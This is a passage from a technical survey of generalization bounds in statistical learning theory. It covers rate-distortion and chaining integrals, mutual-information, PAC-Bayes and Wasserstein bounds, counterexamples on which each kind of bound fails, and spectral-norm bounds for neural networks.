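1. Choosing a sequence matches an index to each copy of the process. With many copies, the best matching approximates the best way for $Z$ to depend on the process, so the expected maximum divided by $N$ tends to $w(\mu)$.
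2. The fraction of sequences within distance $\sqrt N\,r$ of a given one shrinks exponentially with $N$, at a rate equal to $\mathcal R_\mu(r)$ up to a factor of two in the radius. The metric entropy at that distance is therefore about $N\mathcal R_\mu(r)$.

Dudley's integral for the lifted process is then about $\int\sqrt{N\mathcal R_\mu(r)}\,\sqrt N\,dr$, which is $N$ times the rate-distortion integral. Dividing by $N$ gives both directions of the theorem.

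To recover Talagrand's lower bound, we maximize over $\mu$, since the largest $w(\mu)$ is the expected supremum. Liu rewrites the integral with a penalty in place of the limit on error. The cost of describing a point $z$ by a random point $U$ with distribution $P_U$ becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\rho(z,U)^2}{\alpha^2}+\mathrm{KL}(P_U\|\nu),$$

where $\nu$ is a reference measure on $T$ and $\alpha$ plays the part of the scale. The least cost, averaged over $z$, is linear in $\mu$ and convex in $\nu$. By a minimax theorem, maximizing over $\mu$ and then minimizing over $\nu$ can therefore be done in either order. If $\nu$ comes first, the maximum over $\mu$ is just the worst point $z$. By Markov's inequality, most of $P_U$ lies within twice its root-mean-square distance from $z$, so the relative entropy is at least of order $\ln(1/\nu(B(z,r)))$ at that radius. Integrating over $\alpha$ turns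 this into the Fernique–Talagrand functional. A majorizing measure is thus the optimal $\nu$, and the optimal $\mu$ is the law of the index that is hardest to describe.

### A limit on information

The rate-distortion integral depends on where the output tends to fall but not on how much it reveals about the data. Liu adds the second part by choosing a random subset of the lifted sequences instead of all of them. For generalization gaps with scale $\rho/\sqrt n$, the result implies

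$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{r_0}\sqrt{\min\big(\mathcal R_\mu(r),\,I(W;S)\big)}\;dr,$$

where $\mu$ is the law of $W$ and $r_0$ is its root-mean-square distance from the best fixed hypothesis. Keeping only the information term gives a mutual information bound of order $r_0\sqrt{I(W;S)/n}$, while keeping only the rate gives a chaining bound. At coarse scales the rate is usually smaller, and at fine scales the cap takes over.

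*Two-Sided Bounds for Entropic Optimal Transport via a Rate-Distortion Integral* (Liu, April 2026) proves that the capped integral is also a lower bound for Gaussian processes, so it equals, up to constants, the largest $\mathbb{E}X_Z$ over all ways of making $Z$ depend on the process that keep its law and reveal at most $R$ nats. The proof draws about $e^{NR}$ of the lifted sequences at random, because a choice among that many reveals at most $NR$ nats. The random subset is no longer exactly symmetric, but at any radius where the rate is below $R$, each ball contains exponentially many of the chosen sequences, and almost the same number as every other ball. At smaller radii a ball may contain hardly any other chosen sequence, and the cap applies. The last step uses a form of Talagrand's theorem, so this isn't a new proof of it.

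In the one-dimensional example, the largest value is $\sqrt{1-e^{-2R}}$ and the capped integral is $\int_0^{\sqrt R}e^{-u^2}du$.

| Information limit $R$ (nats) | Largest expected value | Capped integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.89 |

Transport comes in through an identity. Write the process as an inner product, $X_z=Y\cdot z$, where $Y$ is a standard Gaussian vector. Then

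$$2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\cdot Z]=\mathbb{E}\|Y\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Z\|^2 .$$

Because the laws of $Y$ and $Z$ are fixed, maximizing the expected value means finding the coupling with the least average squared distance. This is ordinary optimal transport, with the added constraint, when information is limited, that the mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$ is at most $R$ nats. In the example, the average squared distance is 2 when the variables are independent, 0.14 with a limit of 1 nat, and 0 with no limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty proportional to the information gives entropic optimal transport, which the widely used Sinkhorn algorithm solves. In this form, the optimal values for independent coordinates add up, which makes high-dimensional examples easy to calculate.

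The Wasserstein bounds use transport to compare the output's distribution with and without knowledge of the data, whereas the coupling in this theorem matches the random fluctuations in the data with hypotheses. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Wasserstein and information bounds have similar values.

It also concerns the worst algorithm with a given output law and amount of information. In the noisy-choice example on the circle, the output is uniform for every $\varepsilon$, and its mutual information with the data is infinite. The capped integral is therefore the same for every $\varepsilon$, although the expected gap is $1.25\,\varepsilon$. The chained information bound falls with $\varepsilon$ because it uses the information at each scale separately. So even for a Gaussian process, no formula based only on the output's law and its total information can replace the finer bounds.

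### Maximum likelihood and the Bayes estimator

Zadik proves Talagrand's lower bound without lifting, by comparing two ways of estimating a signal from noisy data. Let $T$ be a finite set of points in Euclidean space, and let $G$ be a standard Gaussian vector. Draw a signal $X$ from any prior $\mu$ on $T$, and observe $Y_s=sX+G$, where $s\ge0$ sets the strength of the signal. The maximum-likelihood estimator $\hat X_s$ returns the point of $T$ nearest to $Y_s/s$. The first step is an exact identity:

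$$\mathbb{E}\max_{t\in T}G\cdot t=\frac12\int_0^\infty\mathbb{E}\|X-\hat X_s\|^2\,ds .$$

To see why, fix the signal $x$ and the noise $z$, and consider

$$\Phi(s)=\max_{u\in T}\Big\{z\cdot(u-x)-\frac s2\|u-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

At $s=0$ this is the largest value of $z\cdot(u-x)$, whose average is the expected supremum, and it falls to zero as $s$ grows. Its slope at $s$ is $-\frac12\|\hat u-x\|^2$, where the maximizing point $\hat u$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Integrating the slope and averaging gives the identity.

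The Bayes estimator, which returns the average of $X$ given $Y_s$, has the smallest mean squared error $m(s)$ of all estimators. Half the integral of $m(s)$ over $s$ is therefore at most the expected supremum, whatever the prior.

It remains to compare the Bayes error with the rate-distortion function. Draw a second point from the distribution of $X$ given $Y_s$. It has the same law as $X$, its mean squared distance from $X$ is exactly $2m(s)$, and its information about $X$ is at most $I(X;Y_s)$. So a small Bayes error requires a lot of information in $Y_s$. For Gaussian noise, information also grows at a known rate, since the derivative of $I(X;Y_s)$ with respect to $s$ is $s\,m(s)$. Combining the two facts and changing variables gives

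$$\mathbb{E}\max_{t\in T}G\cdot t\ \ge\ \frac12\int_0^\infty m(s)\,ds\ \ge\ \frac12\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal R_\mu(r)}\,dr .$$

Liu's minimax argument then completes the proof. For two points at distance 1 with equal prior probabilities, the expected supremum is 0.40 and half the integrated Bayes error is 0.25.

In this proof the hardest law $\mu$ is a least favourable prior, the one that makes the signal hardest to estimate across all noise levels. The proof also gives a better constant in the lower bound on the supremum, $1/2$ rather than the $1/432$ that Liu's lifting argument gives with the known constant in Fernique's theorem.

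### Smooth functions near the critical exponent

Liu applies the integral to a regression-type problem in which the law of the output does the work of localization. The Sobolev ellipsoid with smoothness $\beta>1/2$ is the set of infinite sequences $t$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^\infty i^{2\beta}t_i^2\le1 .$$

The coefficients of a function with about $\beta$ derivatives satisfy a condition of this kind. The hypothesis class is the image of the ellipsoid under any map that doesn't increase distances. The data are $n$ noisy observations of an unknown member $m$ of the class, with sub-Gaussian noise, and the estimator $\hat m$ is the member nearest to their average. Then

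$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat m-m\|^2\le c(\beta)\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)} .$$

For $\beta=1$ this is $n^{-2/3}$, the rate found earlier for Lipschitz functions on an interval.

As with local complexity, the squared error is at most a difference between two gaps, here the value of a sub-Gaussian process at the random index $Z=\hat m-m$, divided by $\sqrt n$. The rate-distortion integral stops at the root-mean-square length of $Z$. If $A$ is the expected squared error, this gives

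$$A\le\frac{C_\beta}{\sqrt n}\,A^{(2\beta-1)/(4\beta)},$$

and solving for $A$ gives the rate. The average size of $Z$ replaces the division into shells that local complexity usually requires. The map from the ellipsoid to the class causes no difficulty, because it can't increase either the error of a description or the information in it.

As $\beta$ approaches $1/2$, the constant $c(\beta)$ grows no faster than $(2\beta-1)^{-1/2}$, whereas localizing Dudley's integral gives $(2\beta-1)^{-1}$. The metric entropy of the ellipsoid is of order $r^{-p}$ with $p=1/\beta$, so $\beta=1/2$ is the borderline case $p=2$ for Dudley's integral. The difference already appears in the expected supremum of a Gaussian process over the whole ellipsoid. If coordinate $i$ of $Z$ has variance $v_i$, the rate-distortion integral is of order $\sum_i\sqrt{v_i}$. The variances satisfy $\sum_i i^{2\beta}v_i\le1$,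 so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most $\sqrt{\sum_i i^{-2\beta}}$. For $\beta=0.505$ this bound is 10, while the corresponding sum for Dudley's integral is 289.

Liu credits a referee with a classical proof that reaches the same improved order as the new method near $\beta=1/2$, though the classical proof needs the shells.

The same calculation bounds a learning algorithm's expected gap. If the difference between the gaps at $u$ and $v$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\|u-v\|/\sqrt n$, the expected gap is at most of order $\sum_i\sqrt{v_i}/\sqrt n$, where $v_i$ is now the variance of the output's $i$-th coordinate across training samples. If the algorithm outputs the average of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian sample and the loss is squared, each $v_i$ is $\sigma^2/n$ and the scale has an extra factor of $2\sigma$. The constant is 1 here, so the bound is $2d\sigma^2/n$, which equals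 the expected gap.

### Constants and gaps that aren't Gaussian

Such exact results are rare. Most of these theorems leave their constants unspecified, and the known constants are large. In the one-dimensional example, where the true value is 1, Liu's theorem with Dudley's constant of 12 and Fernique's of 432 gives a lower bound of 0.002 and an upper bound of 43. Two bounds that agree up to constants can therefore differ greatly in a given application.

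A more basic limitation is that the lower bounds apply only to processes that are Gaussian or close to it, while generalization gaps are only sub-Gaussian. Suppose one hypothesis is always right and another is wrong only on inputs of total probability 0.0001. The difference between their generalization gaps has standard deviation $0.01/\sqrt n$, but its smallest possible sub-Gaussian scale is $0.23/\sqrt n$, because the rare error makes one tail much heavier than that of a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. When $n$ is very large, the difference is nearly Gaussian and the lower bound applies with distance 0.01. The upper bound still uses 0.23, so the two bounds do not match.

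Some of the new proofs extend beyond Gaussian variables. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy don't expect lifting to generalize easily, because it depends on Fernique's theorem. They keep the first half of Zadik's argument and replace the exact formula for the growth of information with an inequality that needs only their condition on relative entropy. Liu and Zadik's theorem for random signs matters more for learning, because symmetrization reduces generalization gaps to problems about random signs. Its own rate-distortion integral gives upper and lower bounds for each distribution of the index, and therefore for Rademacher complexity. But Rademacher complexity bounds the one-sided gap only from above.

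## Learning problems on which each kind of bound fails

A bound may be large because the learner overfits or because the bound doesn't account for what prevents overfitting. To tell these cases apart, theorists construct problems on which learning provably succeeds while the bound stays large, and such problems exist for every kind of bound.

### Learning without uniform convergence

A class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable over all distributions exactly when it converges uniformly. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed that this equivalence fails in stochastic convex optimization. There, a hypothesis is a vector $w$ of length at most $R$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the loss $\ell(w,z)$ is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $w$ for every example $z$.

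A simple loss shows the problem. Let each example be a uniformly random vector of $d$ zeros and ones, let $R=1$, and let

$$\ell(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^d z_iw_i^2 .$$

The expected loss of $w$ is $\|w\|^2/2$. A given coordinate is zero in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so with 20 examples and ten million coordinates, about ten coordinates are zero throughout the sample. The unit vector along any of them has training loss 0 and expected loss 1/2, so every bound on the largest gap between training and expected loss is at least 1/2, whether or not it uses chaining.

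Minimizing the training loss doesn't help. Whenever such coordinates exist, adding the tiny term $-\eta(w_1+\dots+w_d)/\sqrt d$ with $\eta=1/(10n)$ makes the minimizer unique, and those coordinates account for over 99% of its squared length. The minimizer's expected loss is close to 1/2, while the origin's is 0. This construction needs exponentially many coordinates, but *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) cites later work showing that avoiding overfitting in general takes a number of examples proportional to $d$.

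A small penalty makes the problem learnable in any dimension. Let $\hat w$ minimize $L_S(w)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. Replacing one example moves $\hat w$ by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, so by the coupling argument for Wasserstein bounds the expected gap is at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$. The penalty adds at most $\lambda R^2/2$ to the excess risk. With $\lambda=2L/(R\sqrt n)$,

$$\mathbb{E}L_D(\hat w)-\min_{\|w\|\le R}L_D(w)\le\frac{2LR}{\sqrt n} .$$

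Uniform convergence can work if the unit ball is replaced with a smaller class. In the example without the extra term, vectors of length at most $r$ have gaps of at most $r^2/2$, so a uniform bound over a small ball is enough for an algorithm that stays near the origin. This requires a proof that the algorithm stays there, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is restricted to an algorithm's likely outputs.

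### Thresholds on a large domain

Generalization bounds for thresholds follow easily from uniform convergence but not from mutual information. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) studies thresholds on $N$ ordered points when some threshold labels all the data correctly. It proves that any learner that always returns a threshold consistent with its $n$ examples must, for some distribution, reveal at least on the order of $(\log\log N)/n^2$ bits about them.

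For a deterministic learner, the proof uses samples that contain the first point $n-2$ times with label 0, a point $i$ with label 0 and a later point $j$ with label 1. The learner has to put its threshold between $i$ and $j$. Its answers can be arranged in a symmetric table with a row and a column for every point, and some row or column contains more than $\log_2N$ different answers. This follows by induction on domains split in half. The lower half has a row with many different answers, all in the lower half, and the upper half has a column with many different answers, all in the upper half. The answer where that row and column cross is new to the column if it lies in the lower half and new to the row if it lies in the upper half, so each doubling of the domain adds an answer.

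The hard distribution puts most of its mass on the first point and spreads the rest over the points that produce different answers. The sample has the required form with probability of order $1/n^2$, and when it does, the output identifies one of about $\log N$ possibilities.

This growth is very slow. Bassily and colleagues show that if a learner picks a consistent threshold at random, its output contains at most $\log_2\log_2N+1$ bits of information about the sample. For 64-bit integers this is 7 bits, which with 10,000 examples bounds the expected generalization gap by 0.016. The growth matters in practice only when the domain is infinite or extremely large.

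There are several ways around the lower bound:

- If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, it can choose from a small cover fixed in advance. For any class of VC dimension $d$, Bassily and colleagues obtain order $d\log n$ bits this way.
- Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, describe a randomized learner whose output need not be a threshold and whose information doesn't grow with $N$. But their limit on it is of order $n$ bits, which is too weak for a useful bound.
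- Conditional information stays bounded for a suitable learner of thresholds.
- Suppose the learner returns the smallest example labelled 1. Replacing one example changes the output with probability at most $2/n$, so the Wasserstein bound with the discrete metric is $2/n$ for every $N$.

### PAC-Bayes with any learner and any prior

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, by Livni and Moran, proves a stronger result for the same class. The theorem covers every learner, including randomized ones whose outputs aren't thresholds, and every prior, even one that depends on the data distribution. For any learner, sample size and number N, there are distributions on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the relative entropy from the prior exceeds N or the error exceeds 1/4. Yet any learner that returns a consistent threshold has error below 1/4 with 99% confidence from fewer than 50 examples.

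No single distribution is hard for all learners, because if the distribution of inputs is known, a uniform prior over a cover of about $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds gives a good bound. Livni and Moran instead choose a distribution for each learner. By Ramsey theory, any sufficiently large domain contains a large subset on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the labels and the order of the points, not on their exact positions. They take the inputs to be uniform on this subset and place the correct threshold in the middle.

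As a test point moves from left to right past the $n$ sample points, an accurate learner's probability of predicting 1 rises from near 0 to near 1, so it must jump by at least about $1/n$ at one of these points. If we move that sample point without changing the order, the jump moves with it. Each position gives a different output distribution, and no prior can be close to most of them. With $M$ possible positions, the relative entropy between the output distribution and the prior is usually at least of order $(\log M)/n^2$, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

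The theorem needs a domain whose size is still large after taking the logarithm $n$ times. For five examples, even a domain of $2^{65{,}536}$ points isn't enough, since five logarithms reduce its size to 1. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on the domain perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), the reviewers objected that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist, and Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's bound can fail. The reply is convincing because the tighter bounds also depend on the relative entropy, which grows without limit.

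Chaining avoids the difficulty for learners that return thresholds or distributions over them. With a ghost sample, the rounding is part of the proof, so the nets can depend on the $2n$ points and the learner doesn't need to know them. At each level, the relative entropy from a uniform prior on the net is at most the metric entropy in the sample distance, which doesn't depend on $N$. The chained bound is then of order $1/\sqrt n$.

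### Convex problems that keep information high

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, first adapt the information bounds to convex optimization:

$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le LR\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;S)}n},\qquad \mathbb{E}X_W\le LR\sqrt{\frac{8\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)}n} .$$

Both bounds are tight up to a constant for some algorithm. But Haghifam and colleagues construct problems on which gradient descent generalizes at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and the bounds don't shrink as $n$ grows.

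In one problem, each example $z$ is one of $2n^2$ coordinate unit vectors, all equally likely, and the loss of a weight vector $w$ is $-w\cdot z$. Gradient descent takes $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$. If no coordinate repeats in the sample, the output is $1/\sqrt n$ in every coordinate that occurs there and 0 elsewhere. The output and the pairs of candidate examples together usually determine which member of each pair was in the training set, so the conditional mutual information is almost $n$ bits. With 10,000 training examples, the resulting bound is about 2.35, while the generalization gap is 0.01. The individual-sample bound is no better, and neither is the evaluated bound, since the loss is nonzero only on training examples and therefore identifies them.

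A common tactic is to add Gaussian noise to the output before bounding the information it contains about the training set. Haghifam and colleagues show that this can fail, using the sum of squares from the first example with a small linear term and the largest positive entry of $w$ added to the loss. Gradient descent moves away from zero along the coordinates that are zero throughout the sample, so the output can be used to identify them. An example with a 1 in any of these coordinates can't have been in the training set. There are exponentially many coordinates, so a noise vector strong enough to hide this information has a very large norm and changes the loss by a constant amount. Even with the best noise level, the bound stays constant. The corresponding PAC-Bayes bounds fail with constant probability.

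Suppose the loss is $\|w-z\|^2$ and the entries of $z$ are $\pm1/\sqrt d$. Livni showed that any learner with excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ must, for some distribution, have ordinary mutual information with its training sample of at least order $d/n^{7/2}$ bits, up to logarithms. The same lower bound holds for the total information about individual examples.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) settled the question for conditional information. With the loss $-w\cdot z$, similar data and $d$ at least of order $n^2\log n$, every learner with excess risk at most $\varepsilon$ has some distribution on which its conditional information is at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The best learners need only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so their bound stays constant as the number of examples grows.

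To be accurate, the output must correlate with the unknown mean $\mu$ of the data. For a suitable choice of $\mu$, it must then also correlate with the sampling errors $z_i-\mu$. After a reweighting of the coordinates, the total correlation is at least of order $1/\varepsilon$. In high dimensions these errors are almost orthogonal, so a vector of length 1 can reach this total only by correlating noticeably with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The output's correlation with a fresh example is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so these training examples can be distinguished from fresh ones.

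Attias and colleagues use this to build an adversary that recognizes a constant fraction of the training set and rarely mistakes a fresh example for a training example. They also conclude that no learner with optimal sample size can base its output on only a small subset of the data. For strongly convex losses, both the sample size and the information fall to order $1/\varepsilon$, so the bound remains constant.

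### Replies and repairs

Livni points out that his example has a uniform bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. For linear losses, the Rademacher bound is $2LR/\sqrt n$. Wasserstein bounds also work well for gradient descent. In the problem with unit vectors, replacing one example moves the output by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.014 for 10,000 examples. In the problem with noise, the output's length is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so bounding its distance from the origin is enough to get the right rate.

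Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, repair the conditional information bound. They project the output onto a few random directions and add noise to get a compressed version $\hat W$. In simplified form, their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta\,I(\hat W;U\mid\tilde Z)}n}+\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average squared difference between the losses on the two members of a pair, and $\epsilon$ is the change in the expected gap due to compression. For linear losses, one random direction is enough. The result is $8LR/\sqrt n$ for every learner, distribution and dimension, and it covers Livni's example too. With $L=R=1$ and 10,000 examples this is 0.08, while the Rademacher bound gives 0.02, so for these problems the repair only recovers what uniform convergence already provided. For a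 wider family of losses that depend on $w$ through linear functions and need not be convex, their rate is $n^{-1/4}$.

Much of the improvement comes from $\Delta$, because the failed bounds allow for loss differences of order $LR$, but the trained models' losses vary far less. In the problem with unit vectors, $\Delta$ is about $1/n$, so even without compression the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln2/n}$, or 0.012, which is close to the true gap of 0.01. In the example of Attias and colleagues, $\Delta$ is at most about $2/n$ for every output of length 1 when $d$ is much larger than $n$, because the differences between paired examples are nearly orthogonal. The bound is then about 0.017. But $\Delta$ alone isn't a general solution, because adding a term to the loss that depends only on the example can make $\Delta$ large without changing any gap. Subtracting the term first avoids this problem.

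Sefidgaran and colleagues also use compression to argue that memorization isn't necessary for generalization. For the linear problem, they turn any learner's output into a new model with nearly the same expected gap. No adversary can reliably recognize a large part of the training set from this new model. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues' theorem, because the new model may be much longer than the theorem allows.

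As Sefidgaran and colleagues note, Attias and colleagues did not evaluate chained conditional information, and Haghifam and colleagues don't consider chained bounds either. Direct calculation suggests that chaining helps. In the problem with unit vectors, the largest difference in loss between two hypotheses is the largest difference between their entries. Measured this way, the output is usually within $1/\sqrt n$ of the origin, so at coarser scales its rounded version contains almost no information about the training data. At finer scales it may contain up to $n\ln(2en)$ nats, but the links of the chain are short. The chained mutual information bound is about 0.2 for 10,000 examples and shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, whereas the ordinary bound is above 4 and grows with $n$.

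The data of Attias and colleagues have independent coordinates, so the gaps of $v$ and $w$ differ by only about $\|v-w\|/\sqrt{dn}$. With this distance, Dudley's bound and the chained information bound are both of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the chained information bound improves on Dudley's by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

### Jumps and badly scaled distances

Wasserstein bounds fail when they greatly overstate the effect of harmless changes in the learned hypothesis. Let the inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$ with correct label always 0, and let an algorithm return the threshold $0.5+0.000001\,s$, where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 whose digits interleave the digits of all the training inputs. The possible outputs disagree only on an interval of probability 0.000001, so the expected gap is at most 0.000001. But the loss on an input jumps when the threshold crosses that input, so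 the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant in the usual distance between thresholds.

With the discrete metric, the Lipschitz constant is 1, but one example determines every $n$-th digit of $s$, so the total variation distance and the bound are both 1. The chained Wasserstein bound of Clerico and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes a bounded gradient. The mutual information is infinite, and the conditional mutual information is $n$ bits. Uniform convergence still gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$.

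Adding a uniform random number between 0 and 0.001 to the threshold solves the problem here. The total variation distance falls to at most 0.001, and the noise changes the expected gap by at most another 0.001, so the original gap is at most 0.002. In high dimensions, noise can add much more to the bound, as the gradient descent example showed.

The Lipschitz constant can also grow with the dimension. Suppose the inputs are vectors of a million random signs, the model predicts $w\cdot x$, and the loss changes by no more than the prediction does. An algorithm sets the first weight to the average of the first input coordinate and leaves the others at zero. Replacing one of 10,000 examples changes the predictions by 0.0001 on average. But the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the length of an input, 1,000, so the bound is 0.1.

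Measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the correct value, 0.0001. But for an algorithm that changes all weights equally, this distance is 1,000 times the Euclidean distance, while a typical prediction changes by only about the Euclidean distance. So the best choice of distance depends on the algorithm.

### Which bounds survive

In the table, a bound survives if it shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ or faster.

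| Problem | Uniform over the class | PAC-Bayes, mutual information | Conditional information | Chained conditional information | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with coordinates that are zero throughout the sample | fails | fails | fails | survives | survives |
| Gradient descent on unit vectors | survives | fails | fails | survives | survives |
| Any accurate learner, linear loss in high dimension | survives | fails | fails | survives | survives for stable learners |
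| Thresholds on a huge domain | survives | fails | survives for some learners | survives | survives for some learners |
| Threshold with the data in its digits | survives | fails | fails | survives | fails |

The chained conditional information bound doesn't fail on any of the five problems, but it can fail on others. One example uses the earlier loss $\sum z_iw_i^2$, with an even number of examples and far more than $4^n$ coordinates. A fraction of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ of the coordinates equal 1 in exactly half of the examples. The unit vector along any of these coordinates has training and expected loss 1/2, so its generalization gap is zero. A learner can choose among them by a fixed code that almost always assigns different coordinates to the $2^n$ training sets that can be drawn from the same $n$ pairs. The uniform bound then fails, and the conditional information is about $n$ bits.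 Chaining doesn't help, because the unit vectors are all far apart and even a coarse rounding identifies the one the learner chose. However, if the code mixes the examples thoroughly, the output is nearly independent of any single example, so the individual-sample information and single-sample Wasserstein bounds are close to zero.

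## What the bounds say about trained neural networks

Many generalization bounds fail on ordinary neural networks. These networks often have more weights than training examples, and they can fit their training data perfectly yet still do well on new data.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals showed in 2017 that the hypothesis class explains little about why trained networks generalize. They assigned random labels to the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Standard image classifiers still reached zero training error, but on new images they could do no better than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. With the correct labels, the same architectures classified most new images correctly.

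Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs but not on their labels. If a class can fit random labels on a sample, its Rademacher complexity on that sample is close to the maximum, and a bound based on that complexity is vacuous for the correct labels too. Bounds based on the VC dimension are also vacuous in this case. An explanation of why trained networks generalize has to use something that differs between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, such as the size of its weights or its margins.

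### Covering a network layer by layer

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a cover that depends on the size of the weights. Consider a network that computes

$$x\mapsto\sigma(A_L\,\sigma(A_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(A_1x))),$$

where the $A_i$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a 1-Lipschitz activation function with $\sigma(0)=0$, such as $\max(0,u)$ applied to each coordinate. Let $C$ be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs and $m$ the largest width of any layer. Two limits apply to each matrix. The spectral norm of $A_i$, the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector, is at most $s_i$. The lengths of its rows, each of which holds the weights into one neuron, add up to at most $b_i$. The distance between two networks is the root-mean-square distance between their outputs on the training inputs.

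1. *Cover one layer.* Suppose the vectors entering layer $i$ have root-mean-square length $c$. The layer's output on the sample, before the activation, is a weighted sum of at most $m^2$ fixed patterns of unit size, one for each entry of the matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most $b_ic$. The output is therefore an average, under some probability distribution, of $2m^2$ patterns of size $b_ic$, with two signs for each. If we draw $k$ patterns from this distribution and average them, the mean squared error is at most $(b_ic)^2/k$. So some average of about $(b_ic/\varepsilon_i)^2$ patterns comes within $\varepsilon_i$ of the output, and the logarithm of the number of such averages is at most about $(b_ic/\varepsilon_i)^2\ln(2m^2)$.
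2. *Propagate the errors.* If the approximate network is off by $e_{i-1}$ after layer $i-1$, then layer $i$ stretches this error by at most $s_i$ and adds its own, so $e_i\le s_ie_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i$. An error made in layer $i$ therefore reaches the output multiplied by at most $s_{i+1}\cdots s_L$.
3. *Multiply the counts.* Each choice of centres for the earlier layers needs its own cover of the next layer, so the counts multiply and their logarithms add. The vectors entering layer $i$ have length at most $Cs_1\cdots s_{i-1}$. Give layer $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the total error $r$ by setting $\varepsilon_i=\alpha_ir/(s_{i+1}\cdots s_L)$. The best shares are proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$.

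The result is

$$\ln N(r)\le\frac{C^2R^2\ln(2m^2)}{r^2},\qquad R=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The entropy grows like $r^{-2}$, the borderline case for Dudley's integral, so chaining gives a bound of order $CR/\sqrt n$ with an extra logarithm. For a classifier, let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every $\gamma>0$, the error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus a term of order

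$$\frac{CR\ln m}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n},$$

up to further logarithms. One may also measure $b_i$ from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity for networks whose layers make small corrections to their inputs.

The number of weights appears only in logarithms, but $R$ can be very large. For ten layers of width 1,000, each an orthogonal matrix, every $s_i$ is 1 and every $b_i$ is 1,000, so $R$ is about 32,000. If $C=\gamma$ and we ignore the logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds a billion. Doubling all the weights multiplies $R$ by 1,024 and raises the required sample size to about $10^{15}$. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks with a given product of spectral norms is at least proportional to that product, so removing the product from the bound requires a further restriction on the class.

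They used the bound mainly to compare networks. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error, and it was larger for random labels. It kept growing after that difference had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed the growth. The raw margins looked similar for real and random labels, but after division by $R$ the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. So the norms differ between real and random labels, while the VC dimension is the same for both.

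The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee at this scale. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) evaluated it for fully connected networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The values ranged from $2\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{16}$, while the actual generalization gaps were about 0.02.

### Low rank and transformers

Trained weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use this to build smaller covers. They split each matrix at a threshold $\tau$. The part with singular values above $\tau$ has low rank, so it has few free parameters, and they cover it by counting them. The remainder has small norm, and they cover it as in step 1. Let $M^q$ be the sum of the $q$-th powers of the singular values, which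 is the rank at $q=0$ and the sum of squared weights at $q=2$. With the best threshold, a layer of width $m$ has metric entropy of order

$$m\left(\frac{MC}r\right)^{2q/(q+2)},$$

up to logarithms. The exponent of $1/r$ is at most 1, safely below the borderline value of 2. For whole networks, the product of spectral norms enters with a power that also shrinks as $q$ does, and at $q=0$ it survives only in logarithms.

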